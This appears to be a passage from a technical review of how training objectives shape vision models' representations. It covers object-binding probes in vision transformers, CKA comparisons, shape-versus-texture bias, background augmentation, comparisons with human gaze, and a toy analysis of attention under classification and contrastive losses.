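Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, decoded whether two patches belong to the same object, a relation they call IsSameObject. They trained their probes on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects. For two patch representations $x$ and $y$, the main probe computes the probability

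$$\sigma(x^\top W y + b),$$

where $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix, $b$ a learned constant and $\sigma$ the function that turns a score into a probability. With $W$ as the identity matrix and $b = -0.5$, two patches that both have the representation $(1,0)$ score 0.5 and count as one object. A patch with $(1,0)$ and another with $(0,1)$ score −0.5 and count as two.

A linear probe, which scores a pair as $w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b$, did much worse. Li and colleagues infer that the network encodes the relation in quadratic form, like the products of queries and keys in attention. But the linear probe would fail whatever the network encoded. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are patches of two different objects, then

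$$w\cdot x_A + w\cdot x_B + b = \tfrac12\big[(2w\cdot x_A + b) + (2w\cdot x_B + b)\big],$$

so the score of the mixed pair is the average of the scores for two patches like $x_A$ and two patches like $x_B$. A linear probe that correctly accepts both same-object pairs must therefore also accept the mixed one.

The comparison with class labels is more informative, because a probe that first assigns each patch to a class and then compares the classes cannot tell two cars apart. The quadratic probe did better than the class-based one, so the features distinguish more than classes. Li and colleagues also report that the quadratic probe did better than plain feature similarity. However, their formulas for the similarity baselines contain a minus sign, which would make similar patches less likely to share an object. If the code has the same sign, those baselines are too weak to be a useful comparison.

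### Four training methods under the same probe

Most pairs of patches in ADE20K belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the quadratic probe's accuracy at the best layer of each ViT-L, and that layer's depth on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Points above baseline | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
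| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Supervised | 84.2 | 11.6 | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 10.3 | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 3.7 | 0.13 |

The probe makes 64% fewer errors than the baseline for DINOv2, 42% fewer for the supervised network, 38% fewer for CLIP and 14% fewer for MAE. Model size matters less than training method here, since the other three DINOv2 models, from small to giant, all score between 86.7% and 88.8%.

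So a supervised transformer holds information about which patches belong together. In the supervised network and CLIP, accuracy stays about the same across layers, so the information remains even in the late layers, where Walmer and colleagues found that the CLS maps of such networks stop following objects.

In MAE, by contrast, the best attention heads of ViT-B overlap with objects about as well as DINO's, but the probe can barely group the patches of ViT-L. The two findings concern different model sizes, but they suggest that a model's attention can overlap well with objects even when its features are hard to group.

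Li and colleagues changed their claims about these networks between versions of the paper. The abstract of the October 2025 version listed MAE, DINO and CLIP as having reliable binding and described binding in supervised networks as markedly weaker. In the January 2026 revision, they report reliable binding in DINO, CLIP and supervised networks, and much weaker binding in MAE. One heading in the revision still attributes binding to self-supervised transformers in general, which the MAE result contradicts.

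The test did not process pictures the same way for every network, which affects how to read the ranking. DINOv2 processed each picture whole, as a grid of 37 by 37 patches. For CLIP, Li and colleagues cut the enlarged picture into regions of 16 by 16 patches, which the network processed separately. Patches in different regions could not exchange information, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage on large objects. The supervised network and MAE have the same native input size as CLIP and presumably had the same disadvantage, so it does not explain the gap between those two networks.

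DINOv2 also changes the original DINO's objective by adding the masked prediction loss of iBOT, which trains the patch tokens directly. In the other networks, labels and captions affect the patch tokens only through the CLS token. DINOv2's lead could come from this patch-level loss rather than from the absence of labels.

A baseline that applies a single threshold to the distance between two patches reaches 77.16%, slightly more than the MAE probe. Li and colleagues define this distance as one between embeddings, but they also say that the baseline captures statistics of the data set, which suggests distance within the image. If they used distance within the image, MAE's features add nothing to what one could guess from the patches' positions.

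### How far the grouping reaches

Two patches of one object usually lie close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbors. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested this by measuring how often the probe links two patches of the same object at different distances. He balanced the training data between same-object and different-object pairs and compared only objects of similar size. The probability of a link fell with distance $d$, approximately as

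$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the signal fades and $c$ is the level at which it settles.

For DINOv3 ViT-L on COCO images, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, with $\lambda$ about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The curves were nearly the same for objects of different sizes, so distance rather than size accounts for most of the decline. Small neural networks and linear probes on products of features also showed the decline, although its size depended on the probe.

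Singal takes the nonzero floor as evidence that distant patches of an object remain linked. A floor of 0.43 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe links equally distant patches of different objects. If that rate were also 0.43, the probe's output would give no information about whether two distant patches belong to the same object.

His results on objects of the same class are better evidence that the signal involves more than proximity. At the best layers of DINOv2 and DINOv3, the probe was 12 to 14 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. When he matched the pairs by distance, the gap was still 12.6 points. With plain cosine similarity, it was only 5 to 6 points. The learned signal combines nearness with class, so a network can link two neighboring dogs more readily than two ends of the same bus.

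Li and colleagues saw the same confusion in a picture with two identical red cars. The probe separated the cars in DINOv2's middle layers but merged them in the late layers. A transformer can distinguish identical patches only by their position codes, and patch positions became harder to decode near the end of the network. A single picture can't show how general this is, but the result is consistent with Singal's larger sample. Methods that group patches by their last-layer features may therefore merge two objects of the same class.

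Singal also compared training methods, using one layer and one probe per network. He reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair. Guessing gives 0.5. CLIP scored 0.85 and showed the same decline with distance, while MAE scored 0.54, close to chance. The MAE result agrees with that of Li and colleagues, but their MAE peaked at a very early layer, so testing a single layer could have missed its best score. Singal did not test a supervised transformer, so the effect of labels on the range of the signal is unknown.

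### Comparing whole representations

Probes test for one property at a time, but centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare two networks' entire representations. Lappe and Giese applied it to the outputs of DINOv2's last attention layer. CKA uses only the similarities between pictures within each network's representation, so it works for networks with different numbers of features, and rotating or rescaling a representation does not change the result.

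CKA compares how two networks arrange the same pictures, so it can be low even when both networks encode the same distinction. For example, suppose two networks are given four pictures: a bird on water, a bird on land, a car by water and a car on land. The first network has a single feature separating birds from cars, with values $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The second has the same feature plus one separating water from land, with values $(3, -3, 3, -3)$. Their CKA is only 0.11 because the background dominates the second network's distances, yet a linear probe could separate birds from cars perfectly in both.

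### Labels and contrastive learning in one ResNet

*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to compare SimCLR with supervised training, in ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from three random starts per method. Each block of a ResNet adds to a running state, $h_{l+1} = h_l + r_l(h_l)$, so one can compare either the running states $h$ or the layers inside the blocks, which compute the additions $r$.

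The accumulated states were similar at corresponding depths through most of the network, but the layers inside the blocks were similar only near the input. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two methods reach similar intermediate representations by different means. This is possible partly because each block's addition can be small relative to the accumulated state. For example, if two states share a component of length 10 and each has an addition of length 1, perpendicular to the shared component and to the other addition, their cosine similarity is still 0.99.

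The two networks' internal states diverged quickly in the last group of blocks. SimCLR's became much less sensitive to the image alterations used in its training, while the supervised network's moved toward the arrangement of the class labels. But linear probes separated the classes better with every layer in both networks, so SimCLR's features became more useful for classification even as they grew less like the supervised ones.

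Most convolutional heatmaps come from the last layers, where the objectives differed most in this experiment. A map from the middle of the network might show much less difference. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss, because SimCLR also trained for longer than the supervised networks (1,300 epochs versus 300) and with stronger augmentation. CKA also does not measure which part of a picture produced a feature, so two networks with similar states could still rely on different regions.

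### Similar objectives across architectures

Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, asked whether objective or architecture influences the representation more. They first compared three ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet. MoCo-v3 and DINO had very similar representations except in the last three blocks, and MAE differed from both. The differences were largest in the attention and normalization layers, and smallest in the fully connected layers that process each token separately.

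Masked Siamese Networks hide patches, as MAE does, but train with a joint-embedding loss rather than a reconstruction loss. Their representations were much closer to those of DINO and MoCo-v3 than to MAE's. Hiding patches therefore does not by itself produce MAE-like features, and the reconstruction loss is the more likely cause.

Shekhar and colleagues then added ResNet-50, a convolutional network, trained with DINO and MoCo-v3, and ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional design, trained with masked reconstruction. A convolutional network and a transformer that both used joint-embedding objectives were consistently more similar than two transformers when one used joint embedding and the other used reconstruction. The evidence that the objective matters more than the architecture is weaker for reconstruction. When they compared layers at similar depths, changing the architecture had about as much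 effect as changing the objective. The two reconstruction networks stayed more alike only when they compared layers at different depths.

They conclude that the objective affects similarity more than the architecture does. This is compatible with the LOST results, in which moving DINO from ResNet-50 to a ViT improved object discovery by 21 to 25 points, because CKA compares pictures with one another while LOST compares patches within a picture. Two networks can agree on which pictures are alike even if only one of them separates a bird's patches from the surrounding water. The architecture can therefore matter a great deal for locating objects even when the objective largely determines which pictures the network treats as alike.

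The comparison also covers only two kinds of training without labels, and includes no transformer trained with labels from the start. Shekhar and colleagues did, however, fine-tune MAE with labels. This made its representations highly similar to MoCo-v3's, and the attention layers went from the least similar to the most similar. This agrees with the change that Park and colleagues found in SimMIM's attention after fine-tuning.

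### What a stronger decoder finds in MAE

How much information decoding finds depends on the decoder. Shekhar and colleagues trained linear probes to predict ImageNet classes from the CLS token of either the last layer or all layers. They also trained an object detector, Mask R-CNN, on the frozen transformers and tested it on COCO. The table gives classification accuracy and the detector's average precision, both out of 100.

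| Network | Last layer | All layers | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8 | 77.2 | 32.6 |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 28.8 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 70.1 | 30.3 |

Probing all layers instead of only the last raised MAE's accuracy by 2.4 points and slightly lowered the accuracy of the other two. MAE spreads class information over its layers, so a probe on the last layer misses some of it. A deeper probe on the last layer also recovered 1.3 points.

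MAE outperformed MoCo-v3 in object detection, mainly on small objects, where it scored 18.7 against 15.5. The two were nearly equal on large objects. DINO scored highest with its small local crops, but fell to 30.0 without them. The same crops had changed the score of DINO's attention masks by less than a point, so they seem to affect what a detector can extract from the features more than where the CLS token attends.

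MAE's score is surprising because the IsSameObject probe could hardly group its patches. But Mask R-CNN, like the deeper probes of Gairola and colleagues, learns new features from annotations, so it can construct groupings that the IsSameObject probe's single product of two patch representations cannot express. The probe's weak result is therefore evidence about how MAE encodes which patches belong together, and doesn't show that MAE lacks this information.

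### Object detectors in early self-supervised networks

Earlier work looked for objects in single units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested every unit of a convolutional layer against 1,197 labeled concepts, including colors, textures, parts and objects. They marked where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared those regions with the outline of each concept. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the intersection over union exceeded 0.04.

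One study compared supervised AlexNets with 12 networks trained on self-supervised tasks of the time, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, adding color to gray pictures and predicting sounds from video frames. All but one of these networks used AlexNet or a close relative. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The task affected which detectors appeared. The network that added color had almost no color detectors, since its inputs were gray, while the network that predicted sounds had some object and part detectors.

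In experiments with earlier self-supervised tasks, features from supervised networks classified images much better than self-supervised ones. Joint-embedding and masked reconstruction methods have since replaced those tasks, so the result no longer applies to self-supervised training in general. On ViT-S, DINO with a linear probe comes within three percentage points of a supervised network's accuracy.

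Counting detectors can also underestimate what a layer contains. When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 features of an AlexNet layer, the number of distinct detectors fell by 80%. The information stayed the same, because a rotation is reversible. In a related test with another AlexNet, retraining the upper layers gave 51.7% accuracy with rotated features and 51.9% with unrotated ones. An object can thus be easy to decode from many units together even if no single unit detects it.

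### From decodable to used

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose a classifier computes its score from two features as $3h_1 + 0h_2$, and $h_2$ records whether two patches share an object. A probe can read $h_2$ perfectly, yet changing $h_2$ has no effect on the score. Similarly, if a transformer classifies from the CLS token, object groupings in its final patch tokens cannot affect the predicted class, though groupings in earlier layers can.

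To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues altered it at layer 18 of DINOv2 ViT-L. They took the part of each patch representation that the probe reads and shuffled it among the image's patches. In a test of separating individual objects, overlap with the annotated outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, even though they retrained the segmentation layer. The DINO loss, which needs no segmentation layer, rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

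The increase in the loss is the better evidence that the network depends on what Li and colleagues shuffled. It does not establish that the grouping information is responsible, because the same part of the representation may also carry class, texture or position. They report no control that shuffles an unrelated part of equal size, which might also have raised the loss. They also say that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

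The probe's scores also correlate only modestly with attention. In a picture with two identical cars and a boat, Li and colleagues compared the scores with the attention weights between patches in the next layer. The correlations in the middle layers were 0.16 and 0.20, so a linear relation accounts for at most 4% of the variation in attention there. In deeper layers, some patches received strong attention from patches that the probe assigned to other objects. Li and colleagues suggest that these may be background patches that the network reuses for internal computation, as in the studies of registers.

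## Behavioural tests with texture, background and human gaze

Researchers can test what a network's decisions depend on by altering a picture and recording how the answer changes. Neither a heatmap nor a probe establishes this. Attention maps do not always match classification performance. On Waterbirds, the largest DINOv2 network attended less to the bird than the smallest one but classified the hardest pictures better.

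Maps also can't separate properties that share a location, such as shape and texture. If a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin, a map that marks the animal is consistent with either answer, "cat" or "elephant". Only the network's answer shows which property it relied on.

### Shape against texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 1,200 such cue-conflict pictures, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. If $S$ is the share of pictures for which a network names the shape's category and $T$ the share for which it names the texture's, then

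$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S+T}.$$

People mostly go by shape, but a supervised ResNet-50 named the shape for 13.5% of the pictures and the texture for 48.2%, which gives a shape bias of 21.9%. It named neither for the other 38%.

Hermann and colleagues varied the objective in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet. One label-free method was to predict how far a picture had been rotated. Another, Exemplar, was an early joint-embedding method that trains the network to give altered copies of one picture similar features. A third, BigBiGAN, learns features while learning to generate pictures. Hermann and colleagues then froze the convolutional layers of every network and retrained the later layers on ImageNet labels. The table gives shape bias in percent.

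| Training | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 29.8 | 21.9 |
| Rotation | 47.0 | 32.3 |
| Exemplar | 29.9 | 14.4 |
| BigBiGAN | – | 31.9 |
| SimCLR | – | 37.0 |
| Supervised, with SimCLR's augmentation | – | 40.4 |

The last row is the most useful control. SimCLR's shape bias is 15 points higher than the ordinary supervised network's, but a supervised network trained with the same augmentation scores 3 points higher than SimCLR. Most of SimCLR's apparent advantage therefore comes from its training recipe. The control also matches SimCLR's long training, so longer training could explain part of the control's 18.5-point gain over the ordinary supervised network.

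Hermann and colleagues describe the effects of objective and architecture as small and largely independent. The three objectives tested in both networks rank in nearly the same order in each, which supports independence, but the sizes of the effects support it less well. Switching from labels to rotation adds 17.2 points in AlexNet and 10.4 in ResNet-50, an interaction of −6.8 points. For Exemplar, the interaction is −7.6 points.

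A network can also have a higher shape bias without recognising shapes better. The rotation-trained ResNet-50 named the shape about as often as the supervised one (14.2% against 13.5%) but named the texture much less often (29.8% against 48.2%), so its bias was higher mainly because it was worse at recognising texture. The supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentation learned to use shape more, naming it for 23.1% of the pictures.

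### How much augmentation matters

The random crops normally used in training keep 8% to 100% of a picture. They cut off an object's outline in a different place each time, which makes shape a less reliable cue, but they preserve most of the texture. When Hermann and colleagues replaced random crops with center crops, shape bias rose by 5 to 9 points in four convolutional networks.

They then added other changes to the training of a supervised ResNet-50, one after another.

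| Cumulative change | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + color distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + three times as many epochs | 62.2 | 71.1 |

With all these changes, a network trained only on labels chose shape most of the time. Together they raised its shape choices by 43 points, far more than any effect of the objective in these experiments, but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Single augmentations had effects about as large as a change of objective. Noise alone added 11 points and color distortion 6, while switching from labels to rotation in the same architecture added 10.

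These results are directly relevant to comparing DINO with DeiT, because DINO combines its label-free objective with strong color changes and blur. The same changes make a supervised ResNet-50 rely more on shape. This does not show whether they also move a supervised transformer's attention onto objects, since shape and texture are both part of the object.

The evidence on architecture is narrower. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention lowered its shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. But each position attended only to a small neighborhood around it, so the result is weak evidence about vision transformers, whose tokens can attend to the whole image.

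Networks that classify images by texture can still encode shape. A linear classifier decoded the shape of 66.2% of cue-conflict pictures from the last convolutional layer of a supervised ResNet-50 (guessing would get 6.25%). The network itself named the shape for only 15.7%. Averaging the features over the picture, the step before classification, made shape harder to decode.

The readout affects this test too. Hermann and colleagues also compared each cue-conflict picture with its five nearest neighbors in feature space, which requires no retrained classifier. Shape matches then made up about 7% of all shape and texture matches for both the supervised and the rotation-trained ResNet-50. With the retrained classifier, the rotation-trained network's shape share had been 10 points higher than the supervised network's.

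### Errors on the same pictures

Two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, therefore measured error consistency, which compares how often two observers agree with how often they would agree by chance. If they answer correctly with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and are both right or both wrong on a share $c$ of the pictures, then

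$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}, \qquad c_0 = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Two networks that are each right on 80% of the pictures would agree on 68% of them by chance. $\kappa$ is 0.5 if they agree on 84%, and 1 if all their errors fall on the same pictures.

The study compared 24 supervised convolutional networks with eight contrastive ones, using 15 collections of altered pictures and more than 130,000 human responses. All eight contrastive networks were ResNet-50s, and three were SimCLR models of different widths. Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency on cue-conflict pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. A supervised and a contrastive network shared errors about as much as two networks of the same kind did. People's errors were consistent with one another's, with a mean $\kappa$ of 0.32, but much less consistent with the networks' errors.

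The human comparison helps rule out the simplest explanation for the networks' shared errors, that some pictures are hard for everyone. The results for edge drawings and silhouettes are more informative than those for cue-conflict pictures. If shape counts as the right answer on a cue-conflict picture, any two texture-biased networks will fail together wherever the texture is strong. Edge drawings and silhouettes have almost no texture to cause such shared errors.

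Supervised and self-supervised networks also behave similarly under heavy noise. As noise increased, people spread their errors over many categories, while the networks tended to give one answer for almost every image. The supervised ResNet-50 favoured "knife", and three contrastive networks favoured "clock". Geirhos and colleagues conclude that training with labels does not cause this.

SimCLR was the main exception. It performed much better on images with uniform noise, low contrast or no coarse structure, and it chose texture in only 58% to 61% of cue-conflict decisions. The other contrastive networks have the same type of objective, so the contrastive loss alone can't explain the difference. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the objective or the augmentation. For texture, a supervised control by Hermann and colleagues suggests it is augmentation. But MoCo-v2 is also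 trained with blur and color changes, so the strength of those changes or some other part of the training recipe must matter too.

Networks can make similar errors even when their attribution maps differ. In Gairola and colleagues' attribution test, a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 localized objects far better than a supervised one, yet MoCo-v2 is also among the contrastive networks whose errors resemble those of supervised networks. The two studies used different images and classifiers, but a large gap in localization is still a poor basis for predicting a large gap in behavior. The error-consistency result covers only contrastive objectives and convolutional networks.

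### Changing the background

Background swaps test whether a network relies on the background to classify an object. ImageNet-9, a common benchmark, contains pictures with new combinations of foreground and background. Some show an object pasted onto a background from its own class, and others show the same object on a background from another class. Both kinds contain cut-and-paste artifacts, so lower accuracy when the background comes from another class suggests that the network relies on it.

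Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, changed backgrounds during training as well as in tests. They trained some ResNet-50s with labels and others with MoCo-v2, BYOL or SwAV. One variant replaced some backgrounds with plain gray, and another replaced some with backgrounds from other pictures. They found the objects with a saliency detector they had trained without labels.

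A third variant uses the structure of the contrastive loss. It gives the two matching views different backgrounds and adds a negative, a picture of something else, on the same background as the first view. Take a loss with a single negative, where $s^+$ is the similarity between the matching views and $s^-$ the similarity to the negative:

$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{(s^- - s^+)/0.2}\big).$$

In ordinary training, the matching views share both object and background, so a network that encodes only the object or only the background can reach $s^+ = 1$ and $s^- = 0$, for a loss of 0.007. With swapped backgrounds, the object-only network keeps the same loss. For the background-only network, the similarities reverse and the loss rises to 5.0.

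Changing backgrounds raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by about 1 to 2 points for all three joint-embedding methods. It also made them more robust on ImageNet-9, especially in the variant with matched negatives. The supervised network and RotNet, an AlexNet trained to predict rotations, gained no accuracy.

RotNet also trains without labels, so its result ties the benefit to matching views rather than to the absence of labels. This fits Selvaraju and colleagues' argument that a network can match two crops of a picture by their background. But RotNet had a different architecture, so the comparison is suggestive rather than controlled.

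Supervised networks may still rely on backgrounds, even though there was no gain in supervised training. The background often helps to predict the class on ImageNet, so a supervised network that became less dependent on it could lose as much accuracy as it gained from using the object better. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures would then stay the same while its answers to pictures with swapped backgrounds changed.

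### Where people look

The best controlled comparison with human gaze covers both supervised and self-supervised networks. In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) trained 36 small vision transformers on ImageNet for 300 epochs each. At each depth (4, 8 or 12 layers), they trained six networks with labels and six with DINO. Training length therefore can't explain differences between the two groups, and the six repeats show how much separate runs vary. The augmentation still differed, because each group used the default settings of its own published code.

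The first set of gaze recordings came from 104 adults and children, about half of them autistic, who watched a 77-second video of 12 short scenes with people in them. For each video frame, Yamamoto and colleagues took the peak of a head's smoothed CLS attention map as the point where that head "looked". If $v_i(t)$ is the gaze position of viewer or head $i$ at time $t$, the distance between two of them is

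$$d_{ij} = \operatorname{median}_t \,\lVert v_i(t) - v_j(t)\rVert.$$

They used these distances to build a space whose origin represents typical human gaze, and measured how far each head was from the origin.

DINO heads were closer to human gaze than supervised heads in all nine comparisons between a DINO group and a supervised group. Even the 4-layer DINO networks were closer than the 12-layer supervised ones, so in this experiment the training method mattered more than a threefold difference in depth. The 12-layer DINO networks were the only group that did not differ significantly from adults with typical development ($p = 0.10$), though this does not prove that the two were equal.

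The comparison used the five heads in each network whose attention was closest to human gaze. A 12-layer network has 72 heads and a 4-layer network only 24, so picking the closest five could explain part of the improvement with depth. It can't explain the gap between training methods, because the supervised networks had just as many heads. The selection also covers the earlier layers, where supervised networks follow objects better than in the last layer. But using a single peak still disadvantages networks that attend strongly to a few scattered patches.

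The best match with human gaze came in layers 8 to 10 of the 12-layer DINO networks. Yamamoto and colleagues took 144 heads from the best-matching layers of the 8- and 12-layer DINO networks, grouped them by the similarity of their attention maps, and found three clusters. In these clusters, 24 heads concentrated on faces, 92 covered whole figures with sharp outlines, and 28 attended to the background. The clustering included no heads from supervised networks, so it doesn't show whether this division is specific to DINO.

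The face heads were closest to human gaze, but they focused on faces more than people did. In three of the clips, their attention was on faces a median of 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults with typical development. They focused on eyes about as much as these adults did, and on mouths almost three times as much. They also picked out animal faces and responded to a single odd item in artificial displays, so they don't detect only human faces.

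In a second collection, with 63 adults and 200 film clips, the resemblance held for drama but was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films. For nature films, a classical saliency model based on color, contrast and motion came closer to human gaze than it had with human characters. Heads that were close to human gaze in the first collection were generally close in the second, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.96, so the choice of best heads was not just a fit to one short video.

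### Regions that people mark as useful

People can also mark the regions they find useful for recognizing an object, which is a different task from watching a film. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used two collections of such markings from online games in which one player reveals parts of a picture and a partner tries to name the object. Both players were people in the smaller collection, which has 200 pictures, but the partner was a supervised convolutional network in the larger one, which has nearly 200,000. Players paired with the network may have learned to reveal what worked for it, which would make their markings a somewhat less reliable record of what people find useful.

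Fel and colleagues compared these regions with gradient maps from 84 networks. They scored each network by its rank correlation with the regions, divided by the agreement between people (0.66). A DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than the DenseNet121, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but scored only 22%.

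This trend contrasts with the texture results. Among 16 ImageNet networks that Hermann and colleagues trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. The two studies used different networks, but together they suggest that "human-like" is not a single scale.

The survey can't establish the effect of labels, because only six of the 84 networks were self-supervised and all six were convolutional. The maps are also computed from class scores, so a self-supervised network's agreement with people could depend on the classifier added to it.

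### Center bias, faces and mechanism

A control in Fel and colleagues' study suggests that a network's agreement with human maps may mean little. They averaged all the human maps into one map, which is brightest in the center, and compared it with the human map of each picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than this average map, which contains no information about the individual picture.

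One can correct for center bias by also comparing a network's attention map for a picture with human gaze maps for other pictures. For example, if the network's map has a correlation of 0.25 with the human map for the same picture and 0.20 with human maps for other pictures, only 0.05 of the correlation depends on what the picture shows. The same test works for video if one compares the network's attention with human gaze from other scenes.

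Yamamoto and colleagues used other controls, including a classical saliency model and three models trained on human gaze. The saliency model was far from human gaze in scenes with people, so low-level contrast does not explain DINO's result there. The models trained on human gaze came close to people in all genres. The controls did not include a fixed point in the center of the frame or a simple face detector, either of which could do well on films that place the main character prominently.

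One scene, in which two boys talk, helps separate the explanations. Viewers looked back and forth between the boys, but DINO's face heads attended mostly to the boy on the right, even though the boy on the left was nearer the center. Center bias therefore does not explain this, but a preference for large frontal faces would, because the boy on the left appeared in profile. The heads processed each frame separately, so they had no access to the movements that signal whose turn it is to speak.

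The heads' preference between the boys did correlate with the adults' over time. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The reported $p$-value, below $10^{-14}$, overstates the certainty because the clip lasts six seconds and gaze samples taken 20 milliseconds apart are far from independent.

The resemblance to human gaze is thus good evidence that some DINO heads find the things people look at, particularly faces. Nearly half of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures contained a human or animal face, so the networks had many chances to learn faces in training. But the supervised networks saw the same pictures, and their best heads matched human gaze less well. That part of the difference must come from the training method, through its objective, its augmentation or both.

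Resemblance to human gaze is weaker evidence about mechanism. People move their eyes from one place to the next, while a transformer computes all the attention weights in a layer at once. *Through the Looking Glass* makes a similar point about language models: agreement between attention and gaze can reveal shared structure even if the mechanisms are not identical. The resemblance also varies between heads. *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation*, which used pictures of baskets and jars, found that some heads of a transformer trained without labels matched human viewing much better than others.

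The map most like human gaze is not necessarily the most useful for classification. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) used maps to choose which parts of a picture a classifier should see. Overall, the classifier performed better when guided by DINO's attention than by UNISAL, a model trained on human fixations. This may be partly because DINO's maps revealed a larger area, since they can mark several separate regions while UNISAL's tend to mark one.

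Timing is a stricter test than location. *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* let attention spread step by step from a central dot across similar patches, and compared the number of steps needed to reach a second dot with people's reaction times. Unlike a still heatmap, this kind of model is a hypothesis about how people group the parts of an object. Distance alone could slow both people and the model, so the informative comparisons are between cases with the same distance between the dots.

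Fel and colleagues added a penalty to the supervised loss for differences between a network's gradient map and the human map at several resolutions. In a vision transformer, this raised agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved accuracy by 4%. The architecture and labels stayed the same, so the transformer could learn to rely on the regions that people mark without a change to either.

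They then tested behavior on pictures that showed only a fraction of the important pixels. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. As more pixels became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a pattern closer to people's than the ordinary transformer's did, although the penalty had applied only to the location of the gradients.

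## Theories of how the objective shapes attention

Fel and colleagues added a term to a supervised transformer's loss, which moved its gradients onto the regions that people mark. Theorists study where ordinary losses would direct attention without such a term.

The usual arguments are informal: joint embedding rewards what two crops share, masked reconstruction rewards information about every location, and classification rewards any evidence that separates the labels. Predicting which region of a picture a network will attend to requires further assumptions, which a small example can make explicit.

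### Three patches under three objectives

In a toy example, each picture has three patches: an object $o$ (bird or car), a background $b$ (water or road) and noise $n$ (a light or dark corner). Each patch is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The background matches the object in 90% of pictures, while the noise is independent of both. An attention layer gives the patches weights $a_o$, $a_b$ and $a_n$ that sum to one.

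For classification, let the label be $y = o$ and the score $\kappa(a_o o + a_b b + a_n n)$, where $\kappa$ is a learned scale. Once $a_o$ exceeds one half, the object's term outweighs the other two combined in every picture, and increasing $\kappa$ brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. The loss can therefore be nearly as low with 60% attention on the object as with 100%, so the optimizer determines how much attention the object gets. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* that gradient descent on a simple softmax attention model tends toward the solution that separates locally optimal tokens from the rest by the largest margin. This rule would select the object here.

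That result needs a perfectly reliable object. If patch $j$ agrees with the label with probability $p_j$, and the patches err independently, the best weights are

$$a_j \propto \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

A partly hidden object that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time gets the same weight as a background that does so equally often. Noise gets no weight, at least with enough data, but in a small training set a network can also use noise to memorize labels. *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (2024) analyzes a supervised transformer when the number of training pictures times the squared signal-to-noise ratio is at least some constant. Under this condition, the signal's contribution outgrows the noise's early in training.

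For contrastive learning, suppose the representation is a vector of the attended patches' values, weighted equally and scaled to length one. The similarity of two views is then the share of attended patches that agree minus the share that disagree. The table shows the average loss with one negative, $\log(1+e^{(s^--s^+)/0.2})$, where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the similarities of the positive and negative pairs.

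| Attended patches | Views share the noise | Each view has new noise |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Object and background | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Object and noise | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.15 | 0.53 |

If both views keep all three patches unchanged, attending to all of them gives the lowest loss, because each patch helps to tell pictures apart. The noise helps more than the background, which mostly repeats what the object shows. If augmentation changes the noise between views, attending to it raises the loss, and attending to the object and background together gives the lowest loss. Attending to the background alone gives a loss of 0.35, the same as attending to the object alone, so the loss does not favor objects as such.

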